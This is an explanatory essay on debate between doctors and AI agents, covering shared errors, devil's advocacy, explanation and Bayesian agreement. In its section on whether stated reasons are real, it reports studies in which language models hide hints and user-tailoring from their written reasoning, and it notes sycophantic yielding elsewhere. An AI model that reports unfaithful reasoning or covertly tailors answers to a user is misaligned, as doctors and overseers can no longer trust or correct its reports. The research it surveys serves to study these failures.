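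Misalignment is also harder to detect than divergence, which a single question can reveal, because it shows only across a range of judgements. A common method is to ask each side how similar various pairs of things are, then correlate the answers. Suppose the doctor rates the similarity of three patients as 9 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 2 for B and C, while the agent rates the same pairs 2, 9 and 3. The correlation is −0.5, so the two group the patients very differently. A real test would need many more pairs. Oktar and colleagues cite research that found 10 to 30 variants of even simple concepts among ordinary people, who wrongly assumed that others shared theirs. Two doctors may therefore need such a test as well.

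Oktar and colleagues also worry that training language models on human ratings, which can make them sycophantic, may reduce divergence without reducing the misalignment. The doctor would then lose the main sign that there was anything to discuss.

### What difference does for accuracy

For numerical estimates, the benefit of difference follows from an identity in classical statistics. When two or more parties average their estimates,

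squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Say the right dose of a drug is 50 milligrams, the doctor estimates 60 and the AI 44. Their squared errors are 100 and 36, which average 68. The mean estimate is 52, and each party is 8 away from it, so diversity is 64. The squared error of the mean is 68 − 64 = 4, much smaller than either party's own.

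If the AI's estimate had been 56, it would have been just as accurate, but on the same side of the truth as the doctor's. Diversity would have been only 4, and the squared error of the mean would have been 68 − 4 = 64. The doctor would have done better to adopt the AI's estimate, with its squared error of 36. More diversity doesn't always help, because an AI that differs by being wrong also raises the average squared error. If the AI's estimate had been 30, diversity would have risen to 225, but the average squared error would have risen to 250, leaving the mean with a squared error of 25.

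Yes-or-no decisions need a different calculation, because nobody can average "treat" and "wait". When two parties disagree on such a decision, exactly one of them is right. A perfect debate would always find out which, and only the cases in which both are wrong would remain. The best possible accuracy is therefore

1 − error overlap.

Suppose the doctor and the AI are each right for 80% of patients. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so a debate that always settles on the right answer when either of them has it would be right in 96% of cases. If both are wrong in 12% of cases, the same debate would be right in only 88%.

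Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that links the overlap to the error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between the errors:

error overlap = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both error rates are 20%, the overlap is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so an overlap of 12% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller error rate. When it equals that rate, the better party is never wrong when the other is right, so a debate that ends by choosing one of the two answers cannot improve on following the better party.

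Even where there is room for improvement, a debate between equally accurate parties raises accuracy only if it picks the right side in more than half of their disagreements. With a 12% overlap, both parties are right in 72 cases out of 100 and they disagree in 16. If the debate picks the right side in a share s of those 16, accuracy is 72 + 16s per cent. A coin toss gives 80%, which is what either party achieves alone, and picking correctly three times in four gives 84%. Li's requirement is therefore necessary only in a weak form. Each party must sometimes be right when the other is wrong, and the reasons must help to identify those cases, but the errors do not have to be independent.

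Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the same ceiling applies to any method whose output is one of the members' answers, including votes and debates. A debate that produces a new answer can exceed it. For example, if the doctor argues for appendicitis and the agent for food poisoning, they may discover that the patient has a kidney stone. If both give the same wrong answer, no debate takes place and the error isn't corrected.

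With three or more advisers, the correlations between each pair's errors are no longer enough to determine the ceiling. Suppose three advisers are each wrong on half of all questions, with no correlation between any two. If either none or exactly two of them are wrong on each question, someone is always right and the ceiling is 100%. If instead either exactly one or all three are wrong on each question, all three fail on a quarter of the questions and the ceiling is 75%. A doctor who wants to consult two agents should therefore count the cases that the doctor and both agents all get wrong.

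### How often people and AI are wrong together

The evidence suggests that people and AI systems share many errors, but usually fewer than AI systems share with each other. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions and records of AI agents that might have behaved unsafely. They compared the majority answer of three people with the answers of two language models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) includes a smaller comparison between two specially trained models and the majority view of 48 experts, on 89 research pitches in management. The table also shows the overlap expected if errors were independent.

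| Comparison | People correct | AI correct | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet | 62.5% | 65.3% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 78.0% |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini | 62.5% | 63.4% | 23.4% | 13.7% | 76.6% |
| *LLMs learn scientific taste* | 41.6% | 62.9% | 22.5% | 21.7% | 77.5% |

The ceilings are nearly the same for different reasons. On the research pitches, the errors were close to independent, but the experts were wrong so often that the overlap was large anyway. In Shi and colleagues' data, people were more accurate but tended to fail on the same items as the models. These figures don't describe everyday tasks, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which both people and models make mistakes.

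On the items Shi and colleagues held back for testing, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models' errors. For someone already using Sonnet, a group of people was therefore a more useful source of correction than Gemini. But when Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, most of them based on how confident each side was, even the best rule for each of 260 configurations averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. None of these rules had the two sides exchange reasons, so the results don't show whether argument would do better.

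Physicians and language models also tend to make different errors in diagnosis. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 2,133 written cases that physicians had already diagnosed. Each model could list five diagnoses. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, a single physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. Two models gave the same wrong first diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did. A weighted vote between one physician and one model did better than either alone. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones leave fewer errors for a physician to correct.

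Some cases seem to be too hard for both physicians and AI systems. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems all gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight of 150 primary-care cases. In seven of the eight, every physician who responded was wrong too.

Forecasting is less encouraging. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people and of the language model GPT-5 on a general forecasting benchmark, and 0.22 on predictions about social-science experiments. Some of this is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. They also show why correlation matters more when people are unsure how good the AI is. A person can then guarantee a gain from using it only if

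γ < δv,

where γ is the largest covariance between the two sides' errors that the person considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and v is the share of variation in the person's own forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and v is 0.3, γ must stay below 0.15. For a better forecaster, with v at 0.1, the limit falls to 0.05. A skilled person can therefore tolerate less overlap than a poor one before the guarantee disappears.

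A second AI from another company may not supply the missing independence, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

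Gorbett and colleagues tested whether it is safer to pair models from different families. They used probes, small programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly. The formula helps explain these results. When both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation by 0.1 reduces the overlap by only 1.6 percentage points, and a slightly less accurate partner can cancel that reduction.

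A hospital can measure how often its own doctors and model err on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues propose recording the unaided clinician's diagnosis, running the model on the same information, and comparing both with a reference diagnosis. In their example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, so the overlap is roughly twice as large as expected. Shared errors are rare, so an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap might exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. At the example's error rates, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

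### Agreement as reassurance

The more errors two sides share, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so an answer they agree on is right 64/68 = 94% of the time. If both are wrong in 12% of cases instead, both are right in 72%, and an answer they agree on is right 72/84 = 86% of the time. Someone who sees only that they agree cannot tell how many errors they share.

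*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to agreement between two AI assessments when it doesn't indicate whether the AI's advice is right. Its 240 participants judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that had both photographs and specifications. Half received only the overall advice. The others also received two separate assessments, one from the photographs and one from the specifications. The experimenters selected the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

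When the assessments agreed, showing them raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but reduced the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants took the agreement as reassurance even when the advice was wrong. When the assessments conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing.

Their response would have made sense if the assessments had been independent. Two independent assessors who are each right 75% of the time are right in 90% of the cases on which they agree. But both assessments came from the same model, GPT-5.1, in separate requests based on different evidence. Participants could not see from the display whether the assessments' errors were related, and they got no feedback that would have helped them learn how informative agreement was. The experimenters deliberately made agreement uninformative in this study,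 so it might still carry some information in an ordinary system.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The tester asks two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose that out of 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim in 10, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 but misses the other 4, in which both models are consistently wrong.

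### Reasons for any side

Li's requirement assumes that an agent's reasons come from its way of understanding the problem. One objection is that a language model can produce fluent reasons for whichever side it is asked to support, so its argument for treatment may give the doctor no reason to change their mind if it could have argued just as well for waiting. The next section takes up the separate question of whether the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its answer.

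As with the devil's advocate, the existence of an argument should change the doctor's estimate very little. Suppose the agent can produce a good-sounding argument for treatment 95% of the time when treatment is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. A doctor who initially thinks treatment is 50% likely to be right should move only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 51%. But the argument may mention a laboratory value that 60% of patients who need treatment have, and only 10% of those who don't. If the doctor looks it up and confirms it, the estimate should rise to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10) = 86%, provided the agent has not left out values that point the other way.

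People may not separate eloquence from evidence. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations contained nontrivial errors but still made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented. It recommends evaluating persuasiveness and clinical correctness separately.

### Genuine and assigned dissent

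Research on human groups suggests that a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each read arguments that seemed to come from other participants but that the experimenters had written. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a higher award. Some participants believed that this was the member's real opinion, while others read the same arguments but believed that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

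The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, while genuine dissent led them to also consider other views. A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed. It also varied whether people knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. Genuine dissent did better than every version of the devil's advocate role. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

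Since the arguments were the same, the difference must have come from what the listeners believed about the speaker. It is not obvious how this applies to an AI. An agent that reached a different answer before hearing the doctor's is a genuine dissenter as far as error overlap is concerned. But a doctor who thinks the agent is a machine that will argue for anything may respond as if it were playing a role.

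Newer experiments with AI devil's advocates have mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three had to choose the best job candidate. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so the group could identify the right candidate only by pooling it. In some groups, a language model that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. The experiment did not test devil's advocacy separately, and the prompts to quiet members might explain the gain, since they could bring out missing information. But *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) found in a similar task with 281 groups that a language model increased information sharing without significantly improving the final decision.

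In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Junior members described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one doubted that it was worth the extra effort. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares an AI that invents its own objections with one that anonymously passes on a real dissenter's objections. The second design is a compromise, because the AI has an assigned role but the dissent is genuine.

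Byun and Wilder tested the statistical effect of assigned dissent by giving a language model various instructions intended to make its errors less like people's. Only one of twelve combinations of instruction and task made the model's errors negatively correlated with people's. In that case, telling the model to reason as a contrarian about the social-science experiments moved the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, and the combined forecast's error fell only from 0.0051 to 0.0049. On the general forecasting benchmark, the same instruction roughly halved the correlation and made the model's own forecasts much more accurate, yet the combined forecast hardly improved.

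## Explaining in both directions

Li's third requirement is explanation in both directions, because different reasons can improve a decision only if each side can convey its reasons to the other.

An explanation in a report serves a reader who wants to know what happened and what to do next. "We treated for a suspected infection because of fever and a fast pulse" is enough for the patient's family doctor. In a debate, the listener disagrees with the conclusion, so the explanation must also let the listener find the disputed step and answer it. Suppose the hospital doctor knows that the nurse took the patient's pulse just after the patient climbed three flights of stairs. The doctor can use this to challenge the conclusion only if the agent has said that it relied on the pulse and roughly how much, rather than merely that its analysis suggests a high risk of infection.

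### Four properties

An explanation is understandable if the listener can follow it and restate it in their own words. It is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the answer. It is checkable if the listener can find out whether its steps are true without taking the speaker's word for them. It is open to challenge if the listener can dispute a single step and the speaker must defend that step or revise the conclusion.

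An explanation can have some of these properties and lack the others. If the agent recommends treatment and cites a temperature of 39.2°C, the doctor can understand the reason and check it on the chart. But the explanation is unfaithful if the agent actually based its recommendation on a colleague's note that mentioned infection. A printout of every calculation inside the agent would be faithful, but nobody could understand it. A surgeon who says "I've seen hundreds of these, and she looks ill" may be giving a faithful and understandable reason, but the agent can't check it. If a screen lists correct laboratory values beside a recommendation but accepts no reply, the doctor can check the explanation but can't challenge it.

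Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down further into three requirements. Changing a stated step should change the answer, the answer should depend on the stated reasoning and not something else, and no critical factor should be missing. They also ask that the reasoning be sound, but less strictly, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. A missing factor is a particular problem in a debate because the doctor can't dispute a reason the agent never gave.

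### Adding up the evidence

Weight of evidence measures how far one item should move an estimate. For a hypothesis H and an item of evidence E,

weight = log [ P(E given H) / P(E given not H) ].

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a fast pulse is twice as common in patients with an infection as in those without one, its ratio is 2. The calculation starts from the odds of H, the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each ratio multiplies the odds, so each weight adds to the logarithm of the odds.

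Suppose 20% of patients like this one have an infection, so the starting odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The agent cites fever, with a ratio of 3, and a fast pulse, with a ratio of 2. The weights below use base-2 logarithms, so a weight of 1 doubles the odds.

| | Odds or ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| Fever | 3 | +1.58 |
| Fast pulse | 2 | +1.00 |
| Result | 1.5 | +0.58 |

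Odds of 1.5 are a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 60%. If the hospital treats whenever infection is more than 50% likely, the agent should recommend treatment. Then the doctor mentions that the patient had just climbed three flights of stairs. Almost anyone's pulse is fast after that, so the ratio for the pulse falls to 1 and its weight to zero. The odds are now 0.75, a probability of 43%, so the recommendation changes to waiting.

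The doctor could have brought the estimate under 50% without showing that the pulse was worthless. It would have been enough to show that the ratio for the pulse was below 1.33, that the ratio for fever was below 2, or that infection was less than 14% likely to begin with. But if the hospital treated from 40% upwards, because a missed infection does more harm than unnecessary antibiotics, the patient would still get treatment even if the doctor showed that the pulse was worthless.

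Weights add only when the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that a fever doesn't change the chance of a fast pulse among patients with an infection, or among those without one. Fever speeds up the heart, so these two findings aren't independent. If, among patients with a fever, a fast pulse is only 1.2 times as common in those with an infection as in those without, the odds of infection are 0.25 × 3 × 1.2 = 0.9, a probability of 47%. The doctor could then accept both findings but object that the agent had partly counted the same evidence twice.

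*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2021 Alvarez Melis and colleagues based a method for interpreting models on weight of evidence. Tim Miller's "evaluative AI" builds on that method and gives the user evidence for and against each option instead of a single recommendation. In Ma and colleagues' Deliberative AI, a person and an AI discuss their views and compare them factor by factor.

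### Attacks and replies

The arithmetic shows how much an objection matters, but not who has answered whom. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed argumentation frameworks to keep track of this. A framework records which arguments attack which, but not their content. An argument stands if every attack on it is defeated.

Take three arguments:

- A: treat, because the laboratory value is high.
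- B: the laboratory value is an artefact, a false reading caused by the way someone handled the sample.
- C: a repeat test confirmed the value.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The most cautious way to decide which arguments stand is to compute the grounded set, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks. Here that is only C. C defeats B, the only argument attacking A, so A joins the set. Nothing else can be added, so the grounded set is C and A, and the argument for treatment stands.

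The doctor then calls the laboratory and adds argument D, that the technician repeated the test on the same spoiled sample. Nothing attacks D, so it is accepted and defeats C. B is then accepted again and defeats A, so the grounded set is D and B. This argument for treatment has failed, but the patient may still have an infection.

If the doctor and the agent simply assert "wait" and "treat", each assertion attacks the other. The grounded set is then empty, because there is no unattacked argument to start from. That seems right, since neither side has given a reason.

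The main weakness of the basic framework is that an attack either succeeds or fails. A repeat test on a fresh sample might cut the chance of an artefact from 30% to 2%, but the framework treats C as a complete answer to B. It also can't determine whether D is true, so somebody still has to ring the laboratory. The two tools work better together because the framework identifies which objection still needs an answer, and the weights show whether that answer could change the decision.

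### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Both tools rely on the agent's stated reasons being its actual reasons. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought, but this text may not show how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 had central claims that depend on the written reasoning being faithful.

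Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

Those two models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Models acknowledged the hints that influenced them at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was only 53.9% for hints that a professor favoured an answer, which is close to the situation of an agent that knows what the doctor thinks. Young also warns that the scoring method matters, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up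 to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A doctor may not see the written reasoning, because many systems display only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion study of the same models, examined 10,506 responses that had followed a misleading hint. Words relating to the hint appeared only in the hidden reasoning in 55.4% of them, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have found no trace of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The share of responses with hint words only in the hidden reasoning was 19.6% for one model and 94.7% for another. The study searched for keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear in reasoning for unrelated reasons, so it may overstate how often the models' reasoning discussed the hint.

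Agents raise a further problem because they look things up, and might learn the doctor's opinion from old emails even if the doctor never states it in the conversation. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on contested questions, such as whether a county should resettle refugees. The models received evidence of the user's leanings in the user's message or through a tool, as either a plain summary or raw material like emails and browsing history. In all 15 models, when an answer matched the user's leanings, the reasoning was less likely to mention a decision to tailor it if the evidence had come through a tool or as raw material. Some answers may have matched by coincidence, with no tailoring to disclose. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help.

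Planted hints are artificial, and Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem without hints. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The two arguments can't both explain how the model compared X with Y. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that an underlying bias towards "yes" causes this.

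The case for written reasoning is stronger on difficult problems. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, its answer must depend on at least some of what it writes. Barez and colleagues accept this, and conclude that researchers should test faithfulness task by task. The doctor still can't be sure that any particular explanation is faithful, because a diagnosis that is hard for a person may be easy for the model.

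### Finding the step that matters

Even if the doctor can read all the agent's reasoning, the doctor may choose the wrong step to dispute. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps contributed to an answer. They cut a model's reasoning off after each step, had the model complete it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If the count jumped after a step, that step had made a difference.

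In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, in similar words. The first check had no effect, but the second found a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. In one set of test problems, fewer than 2% of steps had a clear effect. Language models did poorly at picking out these steps from the text, and even specially trained ones had little success when the original answer was correct. The reasoning came from small models, mostly working on mathematics, so such steps might be easier to identify in a medical argument. A step with no measured effect can also be logically necessary, if the model would have taken an equivalent step on every attempt.

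Du and colleagues also gave a small model 100 everyday moral conflicts, with and without a suggestion that the person describing the conflict was not in the wrong. The suggestion raised the model's agreement with that view from 37% to 95%. It also reduced the share of responses in which at least one reasoning step measurably affected the answer, from 58% to 15%. This is another reason for the doctor to get the agent's reasoning before revealing their own view.

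A more direct way to find the important step is to change the input. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. In one example, Google's Gemma model was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a short piece of code would produce. The code labelled two quantities "max" and "min", though they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The explanation that the names had misled the model therefore passed the test.

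The doctor can do the same with a copy of the patient's record. If the agent says fever was decisive, the doctor can enter a normal temperature and rerun the agent several times. This may work better than looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable form, and none of them improved the investigator's predictions over reading the conversation alone.

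### Agreeing for different reasons

Explanation also matters when the two sides agree. Suppose the doctor and the agent both recommend an antibiotic, the doctor because of a suspected kidney infection and the agent because of a suspected chest infection. A clear chest X-ray should change the agent's recommendation but not the doctor's. Comparing only their conclusions would not reveal that the X-ray could end their agreement.

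Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked which kind of agreement people look for in an AI adviser. Their 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read advice on eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a parent must choose between a promotion and time with the children. For someone who puts family first, one adviser recommended family time because being present matters. A second recommended family time because it would leave the parent free for a bigger offer later. A third recommended the promotion because the money would help the parent care for the family.

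Participants most often wanted to ask the third adviser (40% of choices), which shared their values but recommended the other option. The adviser that matched both their values and their decision received 31%, and the one that matched only their decision received 29%. This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that people don't simply seek out an adviser that confirms their decision.

But the third adviser was also the only one to recommend the other option, so some participants may have chosen it for variety. The two advisers that shared participants' values received 71% of choices, only slightly more than the two-thirds expected if participants had chosen at random. The preference also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say. The experiment inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire and measured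 whom people wanted to ask, so it can't show whether they would have decided better.

### What the doctor can't put into words

These studies all concern explanations that an AI gives to a person. The doctor also has to explain things to the agent, and some of what the doctor knows is hard to state. An experienced doctor may judge that a patient looks well without being able to list the signs. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge.

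The agent can use such a judgement without understanding it if it has a record of the doctor's past judgements. Suppose the doctor thought that 20% of patients with an infection looked well, and 60% of those without one. "She looks well" has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, which lowers the agent's original estimate from 60% to 33%. But part of the doctor's impression may come from the patient's temperature and pulse, which the agent has already counted. If the figures among patients with a fever and a fast pulse are 30% and 50%, the ratio is 0.6 and the estimate falls only to 47%. Like the bias discount, this method treats the doctor as an instrument with a known error rate. It lets tacit knowledge affect the decision, but the agent has no reasoning step it can challenge.

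A doctor who makes a vague objection, such as "this patient isn't typical", may have a reason that they could state with some help. The agent can use the arithmetic to look for it. The doctor might think that infection was less likely to begin with, that a finding means less than usual in this patient, that two findings overlap, or that the agent has missed something. The doctor might also accept the estimate but think that treatment would be unusually risky for this patient, which is an objection to the threshold. The agent can work out which of these would change the decision and ask about those first. It may replace the doctor's objection with one that it finds easier to answer, so the doctor should confirm that the agent's version is right. A sycophantic agent may instead give way as soon as the doctor says "I'm not convinced", even though this adds no information about the patient.

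Even a clear reason may have nowhere to go. A language model can read the sentence "her abdomen is soft", but the predictive model behind it may accept only age, temperature, pulse and blood results. If the agent runs that model again, it will get the same number. What the agent should do instead depends on the reason:

- If the doctor says that the patient takes steroids, which can raise the white cell count without an infection, the agent can reduce the weight of the white cell count.
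- If the doctor reports a soft abdomen, the agent can combine that finding with the model's estimate by hand. With a ratio of 0.4, an estimate of 60% falls to 38%. The agent needs a source for the ratio, and must check that the finding doesn't overlap with what the model has already counted.
- If the doctor says that the patient lives alone and can't come back tomorrow, no change to the estimate will capture the point. It makes waiting more dangerous, so it should lower the threshold for treatment.

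A fluent agent may claim to have taken the doctor's reason into account when it has not. The doctor can test this by telling one copy of the agent that the abdomen is soft and another that it is rigid. If both give the same estimate, the reason probably had no effect.

### Whether checkable evidence is enough

If explanations are unreliable, perhaps the agent should just show the doctor the evidence. Warren and colleagues provide some support for this. They gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, along with a language model's verdict on each and how certain the model was. One group also received explanations of the verdicts, another explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a third neither. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based each verdict on.

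Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. Participants without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

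Because every participant had access to the documents, the study can't show how much the documents improved anyone's decisions. It does suggest that explanations add little when the evidence is short and easy to read. But a patient's record may contain hundreds of results, in which case the doctor needs the agent to point to the relevant ones. Some participants also said the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic, which a document alone could not have revealed.

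Barez and colleagues discuss the related argument that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A model might reach a diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. The doctor can check the textbook argument and may correctly accept the diagnosis. They reply that such explanations may lead doctors to trust the model too much and may hide systematic errors. They also consider the objection that people rationalise their decisions too. They answer that outsiders can often check human experts against documents and other direct evidence, and that researchers can inspect a model's internal activity in a way that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.

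For a single decision, the argument from usefulness seems largely right. If the doctor can verify each step and the agent has left out nothing important, it matters little whether those steps produced the agent's answer. But evidence alone is not quite enough. A temperature of 39.2°C supports treatment only if fever is more common with an infection than without one, and the doctor may dispute how much more common it is. So a debate also needs at least an explanation of how the evidence bears on the decision.

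Faithfulness matters more when the doctor can't check every step, or will rely on the same agent for the next patient. The debate can provide some evidence of it. Once the doctor has shown that the pulse is worthless, the agent's stated reasons support an estimate of only 43%. If the agent still recommends treatment and gives a new reason, either it left that reason out before or its original reasons did not produce the recommendation. One such case proves little, but a doctor who sees this with patient after patient should stop treating the agent's explanations as a guide to what it will do next.

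## When changing one's mind makes both sides more accurate

Suppose the doctor and the agent have explained their reasons, but the doctor still puts the chance of an infection at 30% and the agent puts it at 70%. The agent does better to treat the doctor's 30% as evidence than to split the difference. That means working out what the doctor must have seen to say 30% and revising its own estimate to fit. Two ideal reasoners who keep doing this always end up agreeing.

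### Aumann's theorem

The economist Robert Aumann gave the basic result. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates of some event are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. This holds even if the two have quite different information. The assumptions are demanding:

- The two sides have a common prior. Before learning anything about this patient, they would have given every possibility the same probability. In the arithmetic of the last section, they agree on the starting odds and on every likelihood ratio.
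- Both revise their probabilities correctly, by Bayes' rule.
- Each knows what the other could have learned, though not what the other did learn. The agent knows that the doctor has felt the abdomen, for example, but not whether it was soft.
- The estimates are common knowledge. Each side knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aumann notes that two people can achieve this by telling each other their estimates, provided they trust each other.

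The proof starts with the set of possibilities that remain open given the two sides' common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that the agent says 70%, the agent would say 70% whatever it had learned within that set, so the chance of infection across the whole set is 70%. If it is also common knowledge that the doctor says 30%, the same argument makes that chance 30%, which contradicts the first result.

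Aumann saw that the theorem fits badly with experience, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities. They may have different priors. They may also suspect each other of systematic errors in handling evidence. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think.

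The theorem doesn't apply to the doctor and the agent who read the sudden relief of a patient's appendicitis pain in opposite ways, because they had no common prior. But agreement may not require a fully common prior. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) gives an example in which one side starts out certain that the truth is a or b, and the other that it is c or d. Both would put the chance of a at 50% if they learned that the truth was a or b, so they would agree after learning it. In this example, the two sides only need to read the evidence that actually arrives in the same way.

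### Reaching agreement step by step

Aumann's theorem doesn't describe how two people reach agreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982, and restate in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), that if there are finitely many possibilities and two such people take turns stating their estimates, they will agree after finitely many turns. A standard example has nine equally likely states, which can stand here for nine types of patient.

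Patients of types 3 and 4 have an infection and the others don't. The agent can tell from the record only whether the patient belongs to types 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The doctor can tell from the examination only whether the patient belongs to types 1–4, types 5–8 or type 9. This patient is type 1, so the agent has narrowed the type to 1–3 and the doctor to 1–4.

| Turn | Statement | What the listener can rule out |
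|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent: 1/3 | Types 7, 8 and 9, for which the agent would have said 0 |
| 2 | Doctor: 1/2 | Types 5 and 6, for which the doctor would have said 0 |
| 3 | Agent: 1/3 | Type 4, for which the agent would now have said 1 |
| 4 | Doctor: 1/3 | Nothing more |

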